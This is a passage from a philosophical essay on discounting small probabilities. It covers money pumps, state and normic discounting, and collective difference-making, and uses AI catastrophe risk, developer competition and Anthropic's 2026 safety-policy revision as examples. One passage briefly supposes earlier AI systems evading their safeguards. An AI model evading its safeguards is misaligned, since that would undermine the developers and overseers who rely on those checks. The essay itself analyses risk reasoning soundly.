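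The length of the series also matters. A person who expects to see the button once may press it, because a 0.09% risk is below the 0.1% threshold. If they expect to see it twice, the total risk is about 0.18% and they shouldn't press it either time. With a yearly risk of one in a million, the total is just below the threshold over 1,000 years and just above it over 1,001, so the extra year changes what a government should do in each of the other thousand. A vague threshold would make this change less abrupt, but the advice would still depend on how long someone expects a policy to last, which is often little more than a guess.

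It is also unclear whether the series includes decisions already made. If it doesn't, the government in its final January faces a series of one decision and can ignore the risk, just as the tail discounter in the table did. If it does, two governments with identical prospects could have to act differently because one has already taken ninety-nine years of risk and the other none. It is not obvious why those earlier risks should affect what to do next, since both governments can see that they are over and that nobody died.

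In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao also thinks that the larger series should guide the individual choice, but he uses this idea to support maximizing expected value. He argues that all but the most risk-averse of us, when we consider the series each moral decision belongs to, would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. Zhao is arguing against people who avoid risk rather than people who ignore small probabilities, but his argument suggests that discounters who consider the whole series may end up accepting the expected value theory they wanted to modify.

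Considering decisions together makes a small probability more important only when repetition turns it into a substantial one, as it does with a yearly risk of 0.0513%. Kosonen describes a series in which the probability stays tiny. Satan offers to flip a biased coin every fifty years, up to 20 million times. Tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, and heads brings bliss on so vast a scale that accepting always has the higher expected value. But the chance of heads ever coming up is one in a googolplex, so a policy of refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better. Here, considering the larger series counts against maximizing expected value.

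### Independence

Planning ahead doesn't solve every problem, because tail discounting and stochastic discounting violate Independence, the axiom that a preference between two prospects stays the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect at the same odds. Mixing lowers the probability of each original outcome, so a serious risk can fall below the threshold and be ignored.

Kosonen uses three prospects to show this:

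- A pays nothing for certain.
- B is a 50–50 gamble between winning $1 and losing $1,000,000.
- C pays $1 for certain.

Anyone sensible prefers A to B, and so does a tail discounter with a threshold of 1%. Each can be mixed with C to give a 2% chance of the original prospect and a 98% chance of C. The mixture of A and C has a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing. The mixture of B and C has a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000.

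The tail discounter removes 1% of the probability from each end. This removes the entire chance of losing a million dollars, so the mixture containing B is worth $1. The mixture containing A keeps half of its 2% chance of paying nothing, so it is worth about 99 cents. The discounter therefore prefers A to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A. These preferences would be the same if the possible loss were a billion dollars, which is why Kosonen considers this violation of Independence particularly counterintuitive.

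The same could happen with safety tests. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that tests on a new AI system produce a serious warning. If they do, shutting the system down guarantees a future worth 100, while keeping it running is a 50–50 gamble between catastrophe and a future worth 100.01. If there is no warning, the future is worth 100.01 anyway. A tail discounter with a threshold of 0.1% will shut the system down after a warning. But if the same discounter has to choose a policy before the tests, ignoring any warning seems better. That policy has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which falls entirely within the discounted tail, and otherwise leads to the best outcome. The policy of shutting down still has a 0.1% chance of getting only 100 after the discounter removes the tails.

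### The money pump

Someone with preferences like these can end up paying for nothing. A money pump is a series of trades that each look acceptable to an agent but together leave the agent worse off for certain than if they had refused them all. Kosonen adapts one from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. It has two steps:

1. You hold the mixture of B and C. Before anyone draws the lot that decides between them, a trader offers to replace it with the same mixture minus a small fee.
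2. If you refuse, and the draw gives you B, the trader will let you swap B for A at no cost.

You know that you would accept the swap, because you prefer A to B. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to choosing the mixture of A and C, which you value at about 99 cents. You value the mixture of B and C at $1, so you will pay a fee of up to about one cent to make sure you get it. But you already had that mixture and could have kept it for free by refusing both offers. Whatever happens in the draw, you are poorer by the fee.

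A baseline discounter who starts with the mixture of B and C can avoid this trap. From there, switching to A brings a 1% chance of gaining a million dollars and a 1% chance of losing $1. The discounter ignores both and breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility, which favours A. But as Kosonen notes, this works only if the agent already holds the mixture. If someone offers the mixture as one option among others, the baseline discounter chooses the inferior version.

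One might object that the agent never gave up anything, because someone who is going to swap B for A could never have kept the original mixture. Kosonen replies that this doesn't help, because the argument is about the preferences themselves and faults them for putting a free option out of the agent's reach.

It is disputed whether being open to a money pump shows that someone is irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson claims that there is a compelling money-pump argument for Independence, but also lists the usual objections. One is that the method proves too much, since some infinite series of trades can exploit even people who follow expected utility theory. Kosonen acknowledges that agents with unbounded utilities are open to money pumps of their own, whether or not they discount small probabilities. This weakens the argument somewhat in a debate with fanatics, who usually have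 unbounded utilities. However, the money pump against discounters needs only two trades and involves nothing infinite.

### Sticking to the plan

The best-known way to avoid this problem is resolute choice. A resolute agent makes a plan and follows it unless something unexpected happens, even if they would choose differently when considering the later decision by itself. In the money pump, a resolute discounter would plan to refuse both offers and keep B if the draw produced it, so they would pay no fee.

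Kosonen objects that if the draw produces B, the resolute agent has to accept an even chance of losing $1,000,000 for the chance to gain a dollar, when they could choose to have nothing happen. She thinks no reasonable theory recommends that. Defenders of resolute choice can reply that plans are supposed to justify choices that look unreasonable on their own. She answers that no plan could justify this choice, especially since we can make the loss as large as we like.

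Resolute choice is easier to accept when only gains are at stake. In another of Kosonen's versions, it means keeping a certain good outcome instead of swapping it for a chance of a very good one, and she allows that someone might accept this. Theorists who reject Independence for other reasons might therefore be able to rely on resolute choice. She thinks discounters can't rely on it, because their rule can require them to plan for an arbitrarily bad gamble.

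*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) also considers several other policies. An agent who always takes whatever looks best at the moment escapes the original money pump but pays in a reversed version of it. A rule against paying for anything one could keep for free also works in the original case, but leads the agent to overpay when a third option is available. Kosonen concludes that the Independence money pump makes discounting less plausible, although much of the discussion applies to other theories that violate Independence.

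Discounters could dismiss the lost fee, since traders who know someone's exact threshold are presumably rare. A harder problem arises even without a trader. Kosonen points out that a discounter who could commit to B before the draw would do so, and would turn down free information about the draw's result. In the AI example, the government would rather cancel the safety tests than learn their results, even if the tests were free and perfectly reliable, because it knows that a warning would lead it to shut the system down.

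Kosonen concedes that calling such a choice irrational might beg the question, since it follows directly from preferring the mixture with B, which is the preference in dispute. Someone who thinks that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe doesn't matter should perhaps welcome a policy with exactly that risk. But if the tests produce a warning, that policy requires the government to keep running a system with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, which no discounter regards as a small probability.

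## Splitting by actor

One government made the hundred yearly decisions about AI, so it could at least have considered them as a single plan. A hundred separate developers can't do this, because none of them decides for the rest. Suppose again that each developer has an independent 0.0513% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of 5%. If one developer stops and the other ninety-nine continue, the total falls to about 4.95%, a drop of roughly half our 0.1% threshold.

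People who want to reduce a risk can be in much the same position. A donor to safety research, or the operator of one of many asteroid-deflection systems, may have only a tiny chance of preventing a disaster. But adding risk and removing it differ when nobody else takes part. If the other ninety-nine developers stop, the total risk is 0.0513%, which a discounter can consistently ignore. The operator of the only working asteroid defence faces an almost certain disaster and has a small chance of averting it.

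### Ignoring improbable states

People who say that their choice will make no difference usually mean that it is unlikely to decide whether the disaster happens, not that the disaster is improbable. The developer's choice is unlikely to decide the outcome, but catastrophe has a probability of about 5% either way, well above the threshold.

State discounting is a rule that fits this thought. As Kosonen sets it out, the agent divides the possibilities into states, supposes that no state with a probability below the threshold will occur, and picks the option with the highest expected utility over the remaining states. Ordinary expected utility breaks ties. The developer has three states to consider:

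| | Catastrophe either way | Catastrophe only if the developer continues | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4.95% | 0.05% | 95% |
| Continue | catastrophe | catastrophe | safe |
| Stop | catastrophe | safe | safe |

Kosonen calls a state like the middle one a difference-making state. A state discounter with a threshold of 0.1% ignores it. In the other two states, stopping and continuing differ only in profit, so the discounter continues if that is even slightly more profitable. If all hundred developers reason this way, the total risk stays at 5%. Baseline tail discounters would continue too. An ordinary tail discounter would count nearly all of the 0.05%, because the other developers' risk already takes up the part of the tail that it ignores.

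State discounters avoid the mistake that naive discounters made in the earlier four-state example. They ignore states 2 and 3 for both prospects, find the prospects equal in the other two states, and use the tie-breaker to pick the better one.

### The State Individuation Problem

Like outcomes, states can be described in such detail that the probability of each one falls below the threshold. Kosonen calls this the State Individuation Problem.

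The government's safety programme halves the 5% risk, so there is a 2.5% chance that it makes the difference between catastrophe and safety. A state discounter who uses a single difference-making state will count that chance. If an adviser divides the state by pathway into a hundred states with a probability of 0.025% each, the discounter will ignore them all. The proof about outcomes also applies here, since it assumes only that each piece gets a weight based on its own probability.

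Kosonen finds it arbitrary to divide states by whether an AI catastrophe happens, regardless of how it happens or how much is at stake. Her alternative is to divide them by the utilities of their outcomes, but this has the same problem as individuation by preference, because catastrophes that differ in value count as separate difference-making states. An agent could then ignore a high chance of making a difference, which nobody means by "it won't make any difference".

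### A cycle among three options

The utilities in a state depend on which options we are comparing, so the comparison itself can split or merge states. Kosonen shows what can go wrong with an example in which the threshold is 2% and a machine draws a random number from 1 to 100:

| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
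| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

Pairwise state discounters compare two options at a time, and treat numbers as one state if both options pay the same on them.

- Between A and B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is just large enough to count. A is worth 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 and B is worth $10, so A wins.
- Between B and C, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1%. The discounter ignores it and compares $10 with $1, so B wins.
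- Between C and A, numbers 1 and 2 are different states, because C pays differently on them. The discounter ignores both and compares $1 with nothing, so C wins.

The discounter therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If all three are available, there is no best choice.

Set-dependent state discounters avoid this by comparing all the available options at once. Numbers 1 and 2 are then separate states, so the discounter ignores both and chooses B for its $10. But if C is withdrawn, the two numbers merge into one state again, and the discounter chooses A over B. Whether a 2% chance of $1,000 counts therefore depends on whether C is available, even though the discounter never wanted C.

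The same happens with donations. Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 5% and the threshold is again 2%. A malaria charity would save two lives. A pure AI safety programme would reduce the risk to 3%, and a mixed programme would reduce it to 4% and save one life. If only the malaria charity and the pure programme are available, the discounter counts the two-point reduction and funds the pure programme. Adding the mixed programme splits that reduction into two one-point steps. The discounter ignores both and gives to the malaria charity instead.

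A baseline state discounter compares each option separately with doing nothing. This removes the cycles, but the discounter can then prefer an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Kosonen imagines two equally expensive space programmes. The first has a 3% chance of extending humanity's future from one billion years to two billion, and a 2% chance of extending it to five billion. The second has the same outcomes, except in one state, with a probability of 1%, where it gives two billion years instead of five. A discounter with a threshold just above 2% ignores the chance of five billion years in both programmes. The discounter therefore values the first programme at about 1.03 billion years and chooses the second, valued at about 1.04 billion because it has a 4% chance of giving two billion years.

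### The No Difference Argument

These faults are a reason to doubt state discounting as a general theory. Someone might still accept its basic idea, that a person with only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe should ignore that chance. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she says it is the strongest of the three discounting objections to longtermism that she discusses.

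Her example is a donor with $10,000, who can save about two lives by giving to a malaria charity. Giving the money to AI safety instead would reduce the probability of extinction by an estimated 1 in 10 billion. The figure is 1 in 50 trillion for pandemic prevention and 1 in 33,000 trillion for asteroid detection. All three are far below the thresholds of Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet, though only the last is below Monton's. In expectation, the gift to AI safety does more good if preventing extinction would save more than 20 billion lives, including those of future generations. A state discounter with any threshold above 1 in 10 billion ignores all three probabilities and gives to the malaria charity.

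Kosonen replies with a case in which an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid and costs a little to launch, but if enough launch, one will probably succeed.

Suppose there are 5,000 defences, each with an independent 0.09% chance of hitting the asteroid. If they all launch, the chance that at least one hits is about 98.9%, as with the 5,000 button presses. An operator who expects everyone else to launch has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference, because somebody else will probably hit the asteroid anyway. If the operator expects nobody else to launch, the chance is 0.09%. Both are below 0.1%, so a state discounter saves the cost of launching whatever the others do. If all the operators are state discounters, nobody launches and the asteroid hits.

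Kosonen calls this an Each-We Dilemma, the philosopher Derek Parfit's term for a case in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by those standards. Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, it can arise among people who are impartial and altruistic and who agree on the correct moral theory.

Ordinary tail discounters would do better here if they expected at least one other defence to launch. A lone launch raises the chance of survival from zero to 0.09%, but they ignore this increase because it falls entirely within the top 0.1%. If one other defence is launching, a second raises the chance from 0.09% to about 0.18%, and most of that increase counts because it lies beyond the ignored 0.1%. Each would therefore launch if at least one other did, but none would launch if each expected the others not to.

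### Counting what the group can do

Kosonen argues that discounters need a principle she calls collective difference-making to avoid such cases. Under this principle, agents should take other people's choices into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference.

She describes two versions. In one, agents choose a threshold low enough to prevent Each-We Dilemmas. With 5,000 defences, the threshold would have to be below about 1 in 100,000, and with more defences it would have to be even lower. In the other, agents combine the choices different people face, much as Smith and Monton combine the choices one person faces over time. If the total probability is above the threshold, nobody discounts the small probability in their own choice.

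Kosonen thinks the No Difference Argument fails whether or not this principle is right. If it is right, the donor should consider what everyone working on existential risk can achieve together, which is not negligible. If it is wrong, discounters cannot answer the asteroid case, which makes discounting implausible.

The first half of this reply depends on the numbers. Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, assuming a risk of 0.1% and a relative reduction of 1%. That is a tenth of Buffon's threshold and a hundredth of ours, so a discounter with either threshold could ignore the entire billion-dollar effort. She says the estimate is conservative. With a risk of 5%, the same relative reduction would be 0.05%, which passes Buffon's threshold but not ours. The collective principle therefore gives discounters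 with fairly high thresholds a reason to donate only if they believe the group is bigger or more effective than this.

### Multiplying instead of grouping

People who don't discount can justify small contributions more simply. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, used an estimate that one vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice what the average American would gain from that candidate's victory. A benevolent person should therefore vote if this average gain is more than half the burden of voting. The large number of people affected roughly offsets the small chance. Similarly, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving eight billion people is worth 80,000 lives in expectation, so each asteroid operator should launch unless doing so would be worse than losing 80,000 lives. Kosonen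 points out that discounters can't use this reasoning, because they have already set the chance to zero.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) counts ignoring small chances among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less, although every reactor has many components that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. A hundred reactors with 1,000 such components each would run that risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

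Parfit gives two conditions under which small chances matter, and a discounter can accept only one of them. Many repetitions turn a small chance into a large one, so a discounter who adds up the components' risks can agree that the engineers are wrong. But Parfit also holds that when the stakes are very high, "no chance, however small, should be ignored", which discounters deny. If the stakes have no limit, this principle leads back to Pascal's mugging. The reactor case involves both many repetitions and very high stakes, so it doesn't help much in deciding between the two conditions.

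Gregory Lewis takes a more moderate position in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022). He argues that nobody should dismiss a probability of one in a million or more as a Pascal's mugging, because we routinely act on such risks and think it prudent. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights, but airlines still train pilots to handle it. Any one pilot will probably never need the training, yet most people admire pilots who practise diligently.

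Lewis recognises that splitting risks creates a problem for his threshold. He estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury. Someone who did this every day for eighty years would have about a one in five chance of being injured. We could divide almost any sensible precaution into steps that each address a risk too small to matter, and reject them one by one. Lewis therefore suggests that a risk deserves attention if it reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of dividing it.

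This stops people from dividing a serious risk until each part is small enough to ignore. It also depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable", since bundling could make a far-fetched possibility pass the test. That is less of a problem for Lewis than for a discounter, because he doesn't claim that smaller probabilities should count for nothing. Acting on a risk that passes his test must still be worthwhile by ordinary expected utility.

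### Which group, and what if it doesn't act?

Anyone who relies on the group has to decide who belongs to it. Kosonen asks whether it includes small children, animals, possible aliens and AI systems. One answer is to include only people engaged in the same collective project, but a narrow group can lead to new Each-We Dilemmas with those outside it. She imagines many planets, each with an asteroid approaching and a single defence that will probably miss. If the inhabitants of each planet consider only their own chance, none of the planets uses its defence, although at least one would probably have survived if they had all tried. Including everyone avoids this, but it makes an operator's decision depend on whether somebody in a distant galaxy faces a similar choice. The combined probability may also be so large that nobody ever discounts anything.

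Uncertainty about a group's size also creates a puzzle. Suppose an agent gives a tiny probability to there being countless others with similar choices. If the agent ignores this possibility, it treats the group as small, and ignoring small probabilities seems justified, but if it takes the possibility seriously, the group is large in expectation, and taking small probabilities seriously seems justified.

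The boundaries of a single actor can be just as unclear. An AI company with a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe is above our threshold. If it divides its research equally by risk among four subsidiaries, each has a risk of about 0.075%. A rule that adds up risks only within the same organisation would count this reorganisation as a large improvement in safety.

Other people may also refuse to help. Under one of Parfit's principles for groups, each member ought to act in a certain way if the outcome would be better if enough of them did so, and best if they all did, as long as each member knows this and believes that enough others will act. The last condition is sensible when a lone contribution would be wasted, but it gives the wrong result for the asteroid. An operator who is the only one willing to launch has a 0.09% chance of saving everyone, ninety times the chance of an operator who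 launches along with all the others. Ordinary expected utility therefore gives the lone operator the stronger reason to launch, whereas an operator whose only reason comes from what the group will achieve has no reason to launch alone. Kosonen leaves open whether enough of the others must actually act or only face similar choices.

### Whether membership is a reason

Even if a group can make a difference, it isn't obvious why this should matter to a member who almost certainly can't, since no one member can choose the group's chance of success. Kosonen considers several ways that chance might bear on what a member should do.

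Some philosophers, including Alexander Dietz, hold that groups can have reasons of their own, which give each member a reason to do their part. Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it. A vote for the better candidate may help if it is still open whether the candidate will win and whether enough people will vote the same way. However, Nefsky doubts that her account is about cases like the asteroid, in which each person has a separate small chance of success.

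A rule consequentialist, who follows the rules whose acceptance would have the best results, would presumably launch because "everyone should launch" is a better rule than "nobody should". Evidential decision theory could also justify launching, since it requires agents to consider what their choice is evidence for, including things it doesn't cause. If the operators think very similarly, one operator's decision to launch is evidence that the rest will launch too, and the probability of success given that decision may be high. Kosonen notes that this works only when the agents are similar enough. AI companies with different owners, finances and beliefs about risk may not be.

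Another of Parfit's examples shows that belonging to a group that together helps people isn't enough to give you a moral reason to act. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will take it to a thousand thirsty men in the desert. If the cart is already full when you arrive with another pint, adding yours only makes a pint overflow. You have no moral reason to add it, even if doing so would make you one of the people who together helped the men. A discounter has to explain why the donor with a 1 in 10 billion chance isn't in the same position. The natural explanation is that the donor's money has some chance of helping and the extra pint has none, but a discounter who treats the donor's chance as zero can't use that explanation.

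### AI developers and their competitors

A developer can truthfully claim that its own decision changes the risk of AI catastrophe by only 0.05 percentage points. But all hundred developers could say the same, so the joint risk can still be large. The developer's own share can also matter. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the developer could prevent about 3.9 million deaths in expectation by stopping while the others continued.

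Another argument against stopping alone does not depend on ignoring small probabilities. Suppose a careful developer stops and removes its 0.05 points of risk, but its customers and researchers move to less careful rivals, whose combined risk rises by 0.08 points. The total is then higher than before, so an expected utility maximizer who wanted only to reduce the risk would continue. If the rivals' risk rose by only 0.02 points, the same person would stop. How much the rivals' risk would rise is a factual question about competition, and developers have a commercial interest in a high estimate.

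Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made this kind of argument when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that under the old policy Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped this pledge, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

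Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, attributes its change from the old policy to a "collective action problem". The old policy was meant to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The company now argues that society should care about the risk from all developers together. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

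The policy therefore separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, but it has made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it to.

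People disagree about how much this changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who pushed for the new version points out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the insider accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if others didn't. A commenter there objects that a commitment the company might later revise is still very different from one that was conditional from the start. This seems right, because a developer with a revisable commitment has to pause or publicly change its policy, while one with a conditional commitment can carry on under its existing policy.

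A conditional commitment resembles Parfit's principle, since each developer acts when it believes that enough others will. It can solve the problem if developers can check on one another. But if a developer is 90% sure that each of four rivals is complying, and treats each rival's compliance as independent, it can be only about 66% sure that all four are. With ten rivals, the figure is about 35%. If every developer waited until it was confident that all the others were complying, none might adopt the stronger safeguards, even if all were willing to.

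Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers, decide which of them must analyse their risks, and judge whether their arguments for safety are adequate. It also wants these third parties to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. That is reasonable if the smaller developers' combined risk is low, but an overseer would have to add up their risks to know. In our example, an overseer who exempted sixty developers because each had a risk of only 0.0513% would leave a total risk of about 3% unexamined.

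## Ignoring the abnormal or the unsupported instead of the improbable

All the rules discussed so far use probabilities to decide what to ignore, and small probabilities add up to large ones no matter how someone divides a risk. Some philosophers instead propose ignoring a possibility because it is abnormal, because we know it won't happen, or because our evidence is too poor to give it a definite probability.

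### Normic risk

Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, measures risk by how much explanation an event would need. (Nicholas Smith, who defended discounting in 2014, is a different author.) Most of us would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, despite a tiny chance of killing someone on the way. But we wouldn't get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery where drawing one particular ticket would mean their death, however many tickets there were, even if the lottery was less likely to kill someone than the drive.

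Smith thinks the two cases differ in what we would have to explain afterwards. If someone dies because of the drive, something has gone badly wrong, such as the brakes failing. If the marked ticket is drawn, nothing special needs explaining, because some ticket had to be drawn. Smith defines a possibility as more abnormal the more explanation it would need, given the agent's evidence. The more abnormal it is, the lower its *normic risk*.

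He gives each possibility a degree of abnormality, starting from 0 for the most normal and rising through 1, 2, 3 and so on. An impossibility has an infinite degree. If ab(X) is the abnormality of X, then

ab(X or Y) = min{ab(X), ab(Y)}.

Explaining why "X or Y" is true only requires explaining one of them, so "X or Y" needs no more explanation than the easier of the two. The probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities, by contrast, add up.

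Smith's decision rule is naive discounting with abnormality in place of improbability. The agent chooses an abnormality threshold k and drops every outcome whose abnormality, given the option, is above k. The agent then rescales the probabilities and maximizes expected utility, as in naive discounting.

He calls this normic de minimis expected utility theory, after the regulators' term for a risk small enough to ignore. He claims only that agents *may* follow it. They may also maximize ordinary expected utility.

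### What splitting can and can't do

Suppose someone divides AI catastrophe into a hundred pathways. The catastrophe is only as abnormal as its least abnormal pathway. If the catastrophe is normal enough to count, at least one pathway is too, so dividing it can't make the rule ignore every pathway. The earlier proof about probability thresholds doesn't apply, because it assumed that an outcome's weight depends only on its probability.

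Smith illustrates this with a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing blue asbestos and the same chance of releasing brown asbestos. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, a naive discounter ignores the danger if the two types count as separate outcomes, but not if "asbestos" counts as one. On Smith's rule, releasing one type or the other is exactly as abnormal as releasing the less abnormal type, so a person can't end up ignoring the whole danger just by separating the types.

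The rule also never ignores all of an option's outcomes. An option must have some result, so at least one of its outcomes has degree 0. In Pruss's game, which draws a whole number at random from a very large range, every number is equally normal, so they all have degree 0 and all count. For the same reason, the rule never ignores any ticket in a fair lottery. This gives Smith the verdict he wants about the death lottery, but it doesn't seem to change how an agent treats the St. Petersburg game. A hundred tails in a row needs no more explanation than any other sequence of a hundred tosses, so the agent would still count every prize.

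Smith acknowledges that splitting can still change his rule's verdicts. Suppose k is 2, and ninety-nine of the pathways have degree 3 while one has degree 0. If the government treats catastrophe as a single outcome, that outcome has degree 0 and counts as a 5% risk, so the government funds the safety programme as before. If the government lists the pathways separately, it counts only the degree 0 pathway, which has a probability of 0.05%. Doing nothing is then worth about 99.95 and the programme about 98.97, so the government rejects the programme.

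However, Smith proves that further splitting makes no difference once each outcome contains only possibilities with the same degree of abnormality, because the rule then either counts all the new pieces or ignores them all. Rules that use probability thresholds have no such stopping point. Splitting outcomes this far also deals with bundling, because the mugger's magic is presumably more abnormal than an eccentric's small gift and must be separated from it before the rule is applied.

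### When every pathway is abnormal

If all hundred pathways have degree 3, the catastrophe as a whole also has degree 3. The government then ignores the full 5% risk whether its adviser presents one outcome, a hundred pathways or a list of dates, so consistency across descriptions doesn't make the government any safer.

The same holds when we divide the risk by year or by actor. If a catastrophe would be abnormal in each year, it would be abnormal over the century. A government using Smith's rule would therefore avoid the conflict between its yearly decisions and its long-term plan, but only because it would ignore the risk in both. The regulator would likewise agree with the hundred developers, because they would all ignore the risk.

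Smith recognises the problem. He imagines an earthquake-damaged building whose roof is held up by twenty supports and will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so it would be abnormal for any given support to fail, and therefore just as abnormal for at least one to fail. But if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has about an 18% chance of collapsing. It seems absurd that someone thinking of moving in should be allowed to ignore this risk.

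Smith says we could choose a threshold that makes the collapse count, but concedes that this looks ad hoc without an independent reason for it. He leaves the problem open. He also points out that naive discounters face the same problem, because they could divide the collapse into many improbable versions. This is true, though a tail discounter would count almost all of the 18%.

Smith notes that it doesn't help either to require an ignorable outcome to be both abnormal and improbable, because splitting can make every outcome improbable. A stronger test would add up the probabilities of all the abnormal outcomes and let agents ignore them only if the total was below some threshold. The 5% risk of AI catastrophe and the collapsing roof would then both count. But over a century, the chance that something abnormal happens is probably large, so the test might require agents to count everything,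 including the mugger's promise.

### Whether an AI catastrophe would be abnormal

None of this matters for AI if a catastrophe would need little explanation. Smith explained what makes a possibility abnormal in an exchange with Lundgren and Stefánsson. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), they objected that his rule ignores dangers that are cheap to deal with. Addison's disease and hypothyroidism, for example, are abnormal conditions that can kill if untreated, but the treatments are fairly cheap. They also objected that the worst dangers can be the most abnormal. Building materials can release radon, a radioactive gas, and an extreme level is both more abnormal and more harmful than an ordinary one.

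Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies that abnormality always depends on the evidence. Someone with the symptoms of a disease cannot reasonably ignore it, because if they didn't have the disease, the symptoms would need another explanation. Lundgren and Stefánsson anticipated this reply and pointed to Lyme disease, which may have no clear symptoms early on. Smith thinks a traveller with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore Lyme disease when booking a trip. Finding a bite would change this, because the disease would then be easier to explain.

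His answer about radon is more useful for thinking about AI. He says a high radon level in a sample of building material would call for a special explanation if someone had tested the sample thoroughly and found it safe, but not if we knew only that building materials release little radon on average.

By this standard, an AI catastrophe wouldn't count as abnormal just because experts in a survey gave it a low probability. The fact that no technology has yet caused human extinction might not be enough either. Developers would need something closer to the radon test, such as a good understanding of why a system behaves as it does, or several safeguards that they had tested under realistic conditions. A catastrophe would then require an explanation of how all of these had failed. It would need much less explanation if earlier systems had often evaded their safeguards.

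Two people can therefore agree on the 5% figure and still disagree about whether Smith's rule lets them ignore the risk. The first might think that the method for training advanced AI produces a dangerous system one time in twenty, and that nobody can predict which time. This is like a lottery with twenty tickets, so the rule doesn't let the first person ignore the danger. The second might think the method is sound, but leave a 5% chance that its designers have made a mistake nobody has noticed. A catastrophe would then need a special explanation, so the rule might let the second person ignore it. It is hard to see why the second person should be less willing to pay for protection.

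Lundgren and Stefánsson also argue that something can be abnormal without being rare. A cancer might require a precondition that is abnormal but common, and Smith's rule could then have us ignore a high probability of death. His appeal to evidence doesn't fully answer this objection. Good evidence that each support will hold makes the roof's collapse abnormal.

### Dominance and severe risks

Lundgren and Stefánsson's remaining objection is that the rule can violate statewise dominance. They imagine choosing between two playground paints that cost the same and are identical except that one causes cancer in children with an extremely abnormal genetic condition. If the rule ignores the state in which such a child visits the playground, it treats the paints as equally good, even though the cancer-causing paint is never better and sometimes much worse.

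Smith's first reply is to accept the result, since anyone who may ignore a state may also ignore differences within it. The second is to break ties by ordinary expected utility, which favours the safer paint. A similar tie-breaker failed for naive discounters, but it works here because in this reply Smith applies the threshold to states, as state discounters do.

This is a good answer to the dominance objection, but it doesn't help when protection costs anything. If the safer paint costs a penny more, the two paints are no longer tied, and the agent may choose the dangerous one.

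Smith accepts that his rule can ignore extremely severe possibilities, and thinks it should. Suppose you are choosing between two grocery shops, and the route to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings. On that route, you are slightly more likely to hit the car of an envoy whose negotiations would have prevented a nuclear war. Smith thinks you may ignore this risk and choose the shop with the better prices.

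Most people would agree about the groceries, where the chance is both tiny and far-fetched. The example gives much less support for ignoring a 5% risk. Because Smith also permits agents to maximize ordinary expected utility, a government that funds the safety programme and one that rejects it could both be acting rationally. This extra freedom strengthens Lundgren and Stefánsson's complaint that a theory gives decision-makers little help if it leaves the threshold open case by case.

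### What we know will not happen

Another proposal is to ignore whatever we know to be false. Frank Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024) combines the idea that knowledge should guide action with the idea that we know many nontrivial things. "Ignore outlandish possibilities", by Tomi Francis and Petra Kosonen, is a related proposal. The usual decision rule based on these ideas is to give everything the agent knows a probability of one, then maximize expected utility. If you know that the stranger in Pascal's mugging won't deliver, you should keep your money. If you know that a fair coin won't land tails a hundred times in a row, you can ignore the largest prizes in the St. Petersburg game.

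The difficulty is the lottery paradox. Suppose a fair lottery has 2,000 tickets and exactly one will win, so each ticket has a 99.95% chance of losing. If that is enough for knowledge, you know that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Putting these together, you seem to know that every ticket will lose, even though you also know that one will win.

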